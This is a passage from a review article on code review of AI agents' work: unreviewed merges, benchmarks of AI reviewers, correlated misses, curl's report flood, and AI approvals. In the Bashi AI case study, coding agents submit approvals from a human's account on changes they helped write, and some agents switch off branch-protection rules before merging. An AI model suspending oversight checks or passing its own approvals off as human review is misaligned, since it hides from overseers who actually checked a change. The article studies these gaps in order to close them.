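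Both experiments used code with planted faults, but neither reported how many the reviewers missed. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring this by asking 385 participants to accept or reject a proposed code correction that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted wrong corrections more often when the code was complex, but a label naming a person or an AI as the source had no clear effect. Reviewers therefore seem to be affected more by how hard the code is to follow than by who they think wrote it.

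Even less is known about whether reviewers can tell when they have judged code correctly. The experiment people usually cite is about writing code rather than reviewing it. According to a summary by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, and those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The assistant is now very old, and reviewers may be less inclined to trust someone else's pull request than people are to trust code they have just produced themselves.

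The label experiments can't show whether defects in AI-written code are harder to spot, because they kept the code the same. A direct test would give developers pull requests from their own codebase, some by current agents and some by colleagues, for comparable tasks and with known defects. The defects would have to be about as rare as in normal work, since people may miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Reviewers would also state how confident they were in each approval, so researchers could compare confidence with accuracy. METR's blinded review of agents' and people's patches had some of these features, but it didn't establish how many defects the patches contained or how many the maintainers missed.

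## Merges nobody reviewed and approvals nobody can trace to a reader

The experiments described so far measured how many defects people miss when they read code. In everyday work, it is often unclear whether anyone read the code at all. Many pull requests from agents have no visible review, and an approval from a person's account may have come from an agent.

### How often nobody reviews an agent's work

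*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61%. Only AI reviewers had commented on another 23%, and people had taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

These figures include pull requests that projects never merged, so they don't mean that 61% of agents' code went live unread. They also vary widely by project. When Duma and colleagues counted only projects for which they also had human pull requests, the gap nearly disappeared, with people taking part in 30.1% of agent pull requests (2,896 of 9,616) and 30.8% of human ones (1,718 of 5,574). In the other projects, people took part in only about 10% of agent pull requests. Many of those projects may have a single active developer, with no colleague to ask for a review.

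| Recorded review, in projects with both kinds | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests about equally often, but in different ways. They rarely reviewed agents' work without an AI reviewer alongside. About 26% of their comments on it were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone could write such an instruction after reading the code carefully or after seeing only that a test had failed. Duma and colleagues counted either as human participation. Their category for all other human comments includes both "thanks" and detailed criticism.

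A pull request with no recorded review may still have been read carefully, because someone with merge rights can read every line, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell silent approval from neglect. The developer who directed the agent may also have read the code before the pull request was opened. The share of pull requests that no person read could therefore be far below the 84% on which no person commented.

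Review of agents' work has also become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged pull requests in 2,860 GitHub projects. In mid-2025, over half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By February 2026, about 12% had none, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge agents' changes rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. Projects skipped review far more often for agents' tests than for their bug fixes, which suggests that some of the skipping was deliberate and based on risk.

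### Who counts as a second reader

Agarwal and colleagues count a review even if the only person involved was the one who opened the pull request, so the 12% is less reassuring than it looks. On average across projects, no one else was involved in 40.1% of agents' merged pull requests and 21.5% of people's.

Whether agents' pull requests had independent review more or less often than people's depends on how the developer who directed the agent is counted. If that developer counts as a second reader of the agent's work, 65.5% of agents' pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48% of people's. If the developer counts as the author, the share for agents drops to 25.4%.

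The stricter reading seems better for judging review as a safety check. A developer who reads an agent's code can catch the agent's mistakes, but not a misunderstanding in their own request, and only one person is answerable for the change.

Pull request discussions often don't show how people made their decisions. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand, after excluding those that only bots had reviewed. They saw no sign in 79% of these that a reviewer had asked for or made a change. Good code probably explains many of these cases and inattention explains others, but both leave the same record. Of 353 rejected pull requests, a third had no visible reason for the decision.

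### Accounts of skimming

Developers' descriptions help explain what the counts can't. Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads about code review, then used language models to sort the arguments in a random sample of 3,100. One writer said an engineer reviewing 200 AI-written pull requests in a few weeks was "skimming, not reading". Another complained that "seniors are rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Others had become more suspicious, including one who read every line "like it's a puzzle".

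Agarwal and colleagues theorized from these accounts that reviewers with too much to read look less closely and so learn less about the code, which makes their next review worse. Nobody has tested this whole loop, though it fits the earlier evidence that reviewers' comments become more useful as they get to know the code.

The collection shows what people argue but doesn't measure how common each behaviour is. It overrepresents early adopters with strong opinions, includes companies promoting their own products, and may contain AI-written text.

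### What an approval proves to an auditor

Many companies rely on approvals as evidence of separation of duties, a control that requires a second person to agree before a change goes into use. The idea comes from preventing fraud as well as error. When two people have to agree, one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to cause harm.

SOC 2 is a common audit for companies that handle other firms' data. An auditor checks, among other things, whether the company authorises, tests and approves changes to its software. SOC 2 doesn't require two people to look at every change, but a record of approvals by someone other than the author is a convenient way to satisfy it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) sets out what an auditor can learn about a change from GitHub's records.

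| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The account and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Was the approved version the one merged? | Both versions | How closely anyone read a change assembled from several others |
| Did the required tests pass first? | The result and time of each run | What the tests covered at that date |
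| Did anything bypass the rules? | The current settings | Earlier settings, and merges the rules didn't cover |
| Who merged it? | The account and the time | On whose instruction |

An approval never proved that anyone had read the code, but an auditor could assume that a person had given it and ask that person about it. When agents use people's accounts, the auditor can no longer assume that a person gave the approval.

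### How approvals worked at Bashi AI

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. The engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers, and the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Manji ran many sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in parallel. The agents wrote changes, reviewed the engineers' work, submitted approvals and merged pull requests, mostly through Manji's own GitHub account. By Manji's count, agents were involved in 657 of the 786 pull requests that the team merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026.

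Under the company's rule, a change needed approval from an account other than the author's and had to pass the required tests. At first, administrators could merge without the approval. Until September 27, only 103 of 391 merges met both conditions, not counting automatic updates to outside software.

Manji's account also had the power to change GitHub's protection settings, and the agents used it:

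- On September 25, one session extended the rule to administrators. An hour later another session lifted it again, and nine pull requests went in before that session restored the rule.
- On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and put the setting back ten seconds later.
- From September 30, during urgent security work, scripts switched off enforcement before individual merges and switched it back on straight afterwards.

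Of the 59 merges in the week from September 28, four were never approved and 14 were approved only after merging. Four also went in without a passing test run, because the merge script had read the wrong status and recorded them as passing. Most of these merges happened under an emergency exception that the team had logged, so the agents weren't defying the company. However, the merges show that a rule gives little protection if the agents it covers can suspend it.

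The rule stayed on from October 3. All 263 merges into the main version over the next two weeks had a valid approval and passing tests. But 71 of them (27%) were approved only from Manji's account, and saved session logs show that an agent submitted all of those approvals. In at least 57 of the 71 cases, an agent had also worked on the change. In GitHub's record, these look like one person checking another's work.

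Someone may have read at least some of the 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions personally and had a session pass them on, but left others to sessions instructed to look for faults. Nobody recorded which were which, so even Manji can't tell them apart. By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the version that customers use.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

The rule covered only the main version of the code and the production version, which customers use. On October 14, Bashi's agents had divided a redesign of the user interface into eight pull requests, each building on the one below. Only the bottom one was set to merge into the main version. One engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15, with a review of several hundred characters for each.

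At 17:16 an agent used a single command to merge the upper seven pull requests in a stack, from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged with approvals for outdated versions and before tests on their new versions had started. Those tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

Nothing in this sequence broke the rule, because the seven merges only combined unfinished work. The protection worked as intended when the result reached the bottom pull request. GitHub cancelled the earlier approval because the code had changed, the engineer approved the new version about half an hour later, and the tests passed before the merge.

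The combined change ran to 1,325 lines in 56 files. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take more than six hours. The engineer could have read much of it before the first approval, so the times don't prove that the review was hasty, but they aren't evidence that it was thorough either.

### What the two engineers said they read

Manji asked both engineers to rate, from one to five, how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of the agents' pull requests. One answered 3 and the other 4. The one who answered 3 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

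This engineer also used agents to review code. The agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the comments. The engineer then checked their findings, decided whether to approve the change, and read the exact text before posting it. The engineer exercised real judgement, but mostly about what the agents had noticed, and was less likely to find a defect they had overlooked.

Engineers seem unlikely to have read every line they approved. On days when an engineer approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. One pull request that Manji chose as typical of those with an engineer's approval changed 922 lines. Reading six of that size at 200 lines an hour would take nearly 28 hours. Some approvals were repeats after a routine update, which the engineer who answered 3 said took "close to zero effort", and the lines may include a lot of repetitive code. Even so, an engineer could not read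 everything closely in a working day.

Review still caught problems. The engineer who relied on agents ran one new test five times, and it failed three times even though CI had passed it. The other engineer said review mattered when they "tested the reviewed changes against something outside the diff", such as extreme input values. Both thought only reading the change added little, which suggests that a team with little time for review should spend some of it running the software.

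The approval record can also omit a reviewer's objection. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

### Making approvals traceable

Manji mainly proposes giving agents their own GitHub accounts and reserving approval for people. Separate accounts alone wouldn't stop agents from approving changes, because any GitHub account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. The team would therefore list only people as code owners and require an owner's approval before a merge. Agents could still comment and merge, but their approvals wouldn't count. Requiring an owner's approval also matters where agents don't share people's accounts, because GitHub's own AI reviewer can now give approvals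 that count towards the required number.

Under Manji's proposals, only people could change the protection settings, and the team would log every change with a reason. Someone other than the person who last altered the code would have to approve the final version. A reviewer whose approval depends on a condition would request changes instead of approving. Manji also suggests using GitHub's records to recompute, on a schedule, whether each merge had its approval and tests in time, which is how the study found the exceptions.

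These ideas are mostly untested. When Manji wrote the paper, the team had adopted only the fix to how its merge script reads test results, and agents were still using the lead's account.

The proposals would be a substantial improvement because they would establish who made a decision, but they would not establish what that person read. Manji recommends asking reviewers from time to time what they read. Planting known defects, as psychologists do with rare targets, would be a stronger test because people may overestimate how carefully they read.

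The case covers one three-person team over a short period. The team's lead studied it, with AI help in the analysis and writing, and the engineers were answering questions from their manager. No auditor has assessed the records, so it is unclear how one would treat the 71 approvals. The percentages may not generalize to other companies, but any team whose agents share people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

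### What curl's maintainers tried

Open-source maintainers face a different problem, because they can't decide who sends them work. The best-documented example is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Much of its trouble has come from reports of security flaws. These aren't pull requests, but they take up the same people's time, because someone who knows the code has to read it to check whether the reported flaw exists.

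The curl project used to pay rewards for vulnerability reports, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. AI made it easy to produce convincing false ones. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gives an example that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, tried several defences, according to the technology news site LWN. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Shaming them publicly helped somewhat.

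The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the money encouraged people to invent problems.

Fake reports did become rare, but the workload remained. On the blog daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg dates the start of what he calls "high quality chaos" to about March 2026. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he describes the reports as typically accurate but much too wordy, and argues that ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones. In this case, better AI increased the maintainers' work because they could no longer dismiss reports quickly.

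By late October, about ten new reports were arriving each day. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says all the main maintainers felt overloaded. From October 26, the project required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone could help assess and fix them. Over 90% of earlier submissions had fallen below high severity. But attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is ready.

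Even with more people looking, someone still has to sort the reports. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* counts more than 50 public reports since the change. An Anthropic scanning programme that curl had joined also delivered 45 findings at once. By mid-November, the maintainers had confirmed five as security flaws and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs.

Pull requests written with AI help rose steeply as well. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reports that curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Many contributors were pasting in long AI-written explanations instead of answering in their own words, and Stenberg suspects that some of them didn't understand the change their agent had made. The limit keeps one person from filling the queue, but the queue can still fill up if many newcomers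 each send one change.

### Who bears the cost of review

An AI-written contribution can take much longer to check than to produce. One respondent to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The survey included 239 practitioners from 31 countries, probably the same people who answered the questions about ownership and blocked approvals described earlier.

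About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a problem for 61%, though only 26% called them a major one. The study uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work such submissions leave to reviewers, such as explaining the purpose, testing the change and deciding who will maintain it.

Reviewers responded by requiring more from contributors before starting a review. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason to postpone a review was a vague description that seemed to come from an AI. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria to everyone's pull requests.

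Survey respondents trusted passing tests less when an AI had written the code. For a change meant to tidy the code without altering its behaviour, 52% said they would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation, but only 20% said the same of an AI-written one. The true difference may be smaller, because everyone answered the question about human work first, and the question about AI put more emphasis on the need for an explanation. In the labelling experiment by Butler and colleagues, however, Microsoft engineers rated the same code no differently when told that its author had used AI. The results may differ because people are stricter in a survey than at work, or because they object less to an author who uses AI than to code that an AI mostly wrote.

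Stricter entry rules can shut out capable newcomers, but most respondents wanted to give them a chance. If a newcomer submitted what looked like low-effort AI work, 56% would review it only after the newcomer showed that they understood the change. Only 13% would close pull requests that looked like unedited AI output. A professional response to the first comments convinced reviewers far more than an active GitHub profile did, which makes sense if profiles and polished descriptions have become easy to produce.

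Projects' written policies are often harsher than that. The study cites research which found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions. Most of these policies allowed AI help, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure of AI use. In a larger set of policies, closing pull requests was the most common countermeasure. Curl's experience suggests that a disclosure rule is hard to enforce against people who expect to be penalized for disclosing. A rule that contributors must be able to discuss their change is easier to check, but checking takes a maintainer some time for each change.

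The flood of AI submissions may already be hurting newcomers. Another study cited there estimated that projects merged one-time contributors' work about 18% less often than they would have without it. Some of that drop may be due to worse submissions, and some to good ones that no maintainer had time to read.

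## What AI reviewers catch, and when they miss the same defects as the author

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and a team can run one on every pull request. In the most informative test so far, the strongest model found 72% of the known bugs in a set of open-source pull requests, including most of those that people had missed. Models did much worse on one company's private code. A second AI reviewer finds fewer new bugs than you would expect from its score alone, because reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

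### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest way to review code with AI is to give a language model the changed lines and ask it to find bugs. When Cloudflare tried this, the model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it (*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026). Current systems add several steps before and after the search for bugs.

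AI reviewers begin by gathering context. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's AI reviewer explores the rest of the codebase, reads linked issues and pull requests, and reuses what it learned in earlier reviews. At the online shop, a linked issue might contain the voucher rule. The reviewer also plans how to review long pull requests and notes problems as it reads, because an earlier version that waited until the end lost some of them.

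The search often involves several agents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* presents a system in which agents look for bugs in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. The code's author then gets one summary and a comment on each affected passage. Larger changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25.

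Cloudflare splits each review among up to seven specialist agents, covering areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent merges duplicates, checks doubtful findings against the code, and discards speculation. Each specialist also has a list of things to ignore, which Cloudflare considers the most valuable part of its instructions. The average review costs $1.19 and produces 1.2 findings. The filtering spares developers a lot of noise, but it can also hide real bugs, and Cloudflare doesn't report how often that happens.

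*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as reviewers and found that 75% of their steps were reading or searching, while only 8% ran any code. The agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. When they missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but not understood what was wrong.

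### What the companies' own figures measure

Before Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer internally, 16% of its pull requests got substantive comments, and now 54% do. These figures don't show what share of bugs the reviewer finds.

Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure reflects precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that are right, but not yield, the share of bugs it finds. A reviewer that reports one real bug and misses nine has 100% precision but a 10% yield. The figure probably understates the share of wrong findings, since a busy engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

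The system finds an average of 7.5 issues in pull requests of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines. Per thousand lines, that is fewer than 7.5 issues in large changes and more than 10 in small ones. As with SmartBear's figures from Cisco, the lower density of findings in large changes doesn't show that the AI misses more there.

GitHub's AI reviewer leaves comments in 71% of reviews and none in the rest. GitHub tracks how developers rate those comments and whether they resolve the issues before merging, but neither measure can reveal a bug the reviewer missed. GitHub also tests the reviewer on known issues, but its post gives no results from those tests.

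### How often developers accept the suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent comparison of AI and human reviewers. It covers 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 GitHub projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers proposed and 56.5% of those that people proposed.

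But the AI reviewers proposed far more changes, 88,011 compared with 25,673 by people, so developers adopted about 14,600 AI suggestions and 14,500 human ones. Developers also had to deal with more than 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't use.

An AI suggestion that goes unused may still have identified a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unused AI suggestions that somebody had answered. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, and another 16.4% of the suggestions were unnecessary. In 24%, however, the developer had applied a different fix, so the comment may well have been right about the problem. These shares may not hold for suggestions that nobody answered, which are probably the majority, since about 86% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment.

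### Tests with known bugs

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need pull requests with known bugs, which they can find by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this for 174 pull requests in open-source Python projects.

Yang and colleagues tested AI review agents on 1,000 pull requests with known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and people discovered it only afterwards in the rest. The agents weren't told that there was a bug, and it counted as caught only if it was among an agent's five most important findings.

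| AI reviewer | Test | Found, of bugs people caught before merging | Found, of bugs people discovered after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Code Assist | Pereira and colleagues | not tested | 8.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Pereira and colleagues | not tested | 33.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Yang and colleagues | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yang and colleagues | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yang and colleagues | 79.6% | 64.2% |

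Pereira and colleagues report that even the best systems find only about a third of bugs, a lower rate than in Yang and colleagues' test. The difference comes mainly from the newer models that Yang and colleagues included, and from the bugs that people had already caught, which are easier. GPT-5 mini did almost equally well in both tests. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of all the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, tested as the leading model of five months earlier, found 47.7%.

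AI judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that judged it by its comments would have been very satisfied with it, despite the bugs it missed.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) tested whether AI tools find the issues that human reviewers had raised in their comments. The tools, which included Claude Code and Codex, identified about 40% of them.

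None of these figures is a true yield, because the tests leave out bugs that nobody has discovered. They may also be too high for ordinary company code. When Yang and colleagues tested four leading models on 800 pull requests from a large company's private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project, or what happened when the program ran. The difference in visibility explained about a fifth of the drop. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code during training.

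Agents had trouble with some of the same things as people. They missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. They also did worse on pull requests that fixed an earlier bug, perhaps because they focused more on whether the fix worked than on what else it might break.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the defects. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of the defects (30% of 30%) get past both. If they always miss the same defects, 30% get past both, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Real pairs are nearly always somewhere in between.

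Let *a* and *b* be the shares of defects that the two reviewers miss, and *P* the share that both miss. The correlation between their misses is

φ = (P − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The top line is how far the overlap exceeds what chance would produce. The bottom line scales the result so that φ is 0 for unrelated misses and, when *a* and *b* are equal, 1 for identical ones. Solving for *P* gives

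P = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

When both reviewers miss 30%, this becomes 0.09 + 0.21φ.

| Correlation (φ) | Share that both miss | Defects that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 132 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 195 |
| 1 | 30% | 300 |

A single reviewer lets 300 defects through. If a second reviewer's misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, adding that reviewer reduces the number to 195. This is worthwhile, but it leaves more than twice as many defects as a team would expect if it assumed the two checks were independent.

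Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are harder to spot than others. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of the easy defects and 50% of the hard ones, and that there are equal numbers of each. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, they both miss 1% of the easy defects and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% of all defects. That is a correlation of 0.19, so a modest correlation alone doesn't prove that two models share a blind spot.

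### Whether a different model helps

Models seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors were more alike when both models were accurate, came from the same developer, or shared a base design. That evidence comes largely from models choosing the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and it may not apply to overlooking the same bug.

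In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested review on 150 errors planted in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One new review by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

That advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be chance. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31.

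Only ten of the 30 items were code, and on those the same-model reviews had the best combined score for yield and precision. Song also used a program to match findings to errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

Yang and colleagues found no benefit from combining reviews by different models rather than by the same one. Combining three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average share of bugs it found from 57% to 61%, while combining one review from each of three different models gave 60%. Both methods cost more than three times as much as one review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its average to 63% and cost no more than the original review.

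In their results, Claude Opus 5 missed 20% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36% of those that the reviewers had missed. People and the model therefore tended to miss the same bugs, but the correlation was only about 0.17 in this sample, where people had caught half the bugs and missed half. Differences in the bugs' difficulty could alone produce roughly that correlation. The tests used different material, so the figure can't be compared precisely with Song's 0.31, but it suggests that a person and an AI may complement each other better than two AIs do.

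### When the author and the reviewer share a mistake

The calculation above treats both reviewers alike, but the author's position is different, because every defect in a pull request is one the author has already overlooked. When the author is an AI agent, what matters most is how well an AI reviewer finds the defects that agent leaves behind, and none of these tests measures that. The bugs in the two benchmarks come from years of open-source history, so people probably wrote most of them. Claude planted the errors in Song's experiment on purpose, so they didn't come from its own misunderstandings.

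The gap matters because agents review their own work. In Zhong and colleagues' data, agents reviewed agent-written code in 928 conversations, and in 94% of these the reviewing agent had also written the code.

An author's explanation can lead a reviewer to make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues describe a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for testing websites. All the models they examined approved it because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In another case, Claude Opus 5 treated a faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

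An AI reviewer from any company could miss that the online shop's payment function can charge a customer twice, because the code does what its description states.

In Song's experiment, starting the review in a new conversation, without the discussion that produced the code, raised the combined score for yield and precision only from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could be chance. It still seems a sensible precaution, but a different source of information may help more than a new conversation or a new model. For the payment function, that could be the payment service's documentation or a test against a service that charges the card but doesn't reply.

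### What people do with AI comments

A person and an AI that would miss different bugs when working separately may miss the same ones when working together. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and others from a complete list of the planted problems, which they believed was written by an AI.

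Developers who reviewed code with GPT-4's help kept 89% of its findings and mostly commented on the places it had pointed out, while those who worked alone commented on a much wider range of places. GPT-4's help increased the number of minor problems developers found, but not the number of serious ones.

GPT-4 is old, and a current model would point to more of the serious bugs. The result for the complete list is more likely to still hold, because it doesn't depend on how good the model was. Developers given a list of every planted problem saved no time compared with those who started without one, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They also concentrated on the listed places, which does no harm when the list is complete but is a serious weakness when it omits a quarter of the bugs.

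AI help can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which an AI wrote fixes for reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt they had to check the AI's code too. Collapsing the fixes on the reviewer's screen removed the delay.

Developers are more positive. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But those who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't, probably because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI.

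In the same survey, 89% of those who saw AI comments said they checked whether the comments were valid. The engineer at Bashi AI did the same with agents' findings before approving. This check protects against false alarms but not against bugs the AI missed. Reading the change before opening the AI's comments should keep a reviewer more independent, though none of these studies tested this. It would also eliminate any time savings.

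### Monperrus's case for ending routine review

Monperrus argued in June 2026 that agents can serve every purpose of code review at least as well as people. He called human review of AI-written code a dead end because people approve what looks right and can't keep up. He also argued that, for routine changes, the drawbacks of human review now outweigh its benefits.

His evidence for the first claim, that AI finds defects about as well as trained reviewers, is weak. He cites two papers from 2022 and 2023, on models much less capable than today's. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) tested the somewhat newer ChatGPT-4 on 240 pull requests. ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers but identified only 10% of the problems they had reported.

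He also cites SWE-bench, where agents solve most of the tasks. But those tasks include a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to notice that a problem exists.

Newer evidence supports Monperrus much better than the papers he cites do. Claude Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Monperrus also predicts that agents will leave fewer and fewer bugs for people to catch, and that seems to be happening. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 41% of the bugs that people had caught, and Claude Opus 5 missed 20%. Newer models have come out since, so the share may now be lower.

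Yang and colleagues calculate that humans and Claude Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their test, compared with 71.9% for the model alone, so removing the human reviewers would mean missing another 10.2%. The combined figure depends on the design of the test, because people caught half of the bugs and the model caught 64.2% of the other half. Human reviewers would add much less in a project where they barely read the code.

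Monperrus says such inattention is common with AI-written code, but he cites the 2015 talk from Microsoft, which predates coding agents. The developers' accounts and the records from Bashi AI are better evidence, though they don't show that human review catches nothing. His argument about capacity is stronger, since a team whose output triples can't read it all in the same hours.

Monperrus's case is weaker on knowledge transfer. He argues that agents can explain each change on demand, in more detail than a busy colleague would. They can, but a developer who no longer reviews code has less reason to read the explanations. One developer told Newman and colleagues that review was "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". Agarwal and colleagues theorize that full automation would also weaken people's ability to review, because they would get less practice. Monperrus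 acknowledges that teams would lose some informal conversation and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead.

His claim about costs is plausible, though he offers no calculation for it. Yang and colleagues paid about $3 for each ten-minute review by Claude Opus 5. A person reading 200 lines an hour would cost far more for all but the smallest changes. But he is wrong to call AI reviews deterministic, meaning that the same code always gets the same review. In Song's records, three reviews of the same material by the same model found 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors.

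Monperrus recognises that AI reviewers can miss defects and proposes using several, perhaps based on different models, and merging a change only if they all agree. As in the earlier calculation for two checks, the benefit depends on how much the reviewers' misses overlap. The gains from adding models have been modest so far.

*The End of Code Review* proposes keeping human reviewers for high-risk changes, while Yang and colleagues would let agents work alone on narrow changes with little potential for harm. In practice, they disagree less than the paper's title suggests, and both positions require a reliable way to tell which changes are routine.

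### When the AI reviewer can approve

GitHub already lets projects act on Monperrus's proposal. Since September 1, 2026, every review by its AI reviewer, Copilot, has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a project requires. If a project requires only one approval, a change can then be merged without any person having read it.

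The option is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and GitHub cancels Copilot's approval if anyone changes the code afterwards, as it does with a human reviewer's approval.

Cloudflare's AI reviewer can approve or block pull requests, whereas Anthropic's doesn't approve them. Cloudflare's rules deliberately favour approval, so a change with a single warning still goes through. Developers can override a block by writing "break glass", and did so in 0.6% of pull requests in the first month. This low rate suggests the system rarely obstructs developers, but it doesn't show whether the approved changes were sound.

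When an AI reviewer can approve pull requests instead of only commenting on them, a review with no findings may be enough to release the code, a decision otherwise left to a person. Suppose 20 of every 100 pull requests contain a bug, and the AI catches 70% of those 20 without raising any false alarms. It approves the other 86, of which six, or about 7%, contain a bug. If it catches only half, as might happen in an unfamiliar private codebase, it approves 90, and about 11% of those contain a bug.

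Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bugs can do, which you can't reliably judge from a change's size or how ordinary it looks. Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its services that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken the service's authentication. The AI reviewer caught it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have.

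## Choosing by risk which changes a person reads

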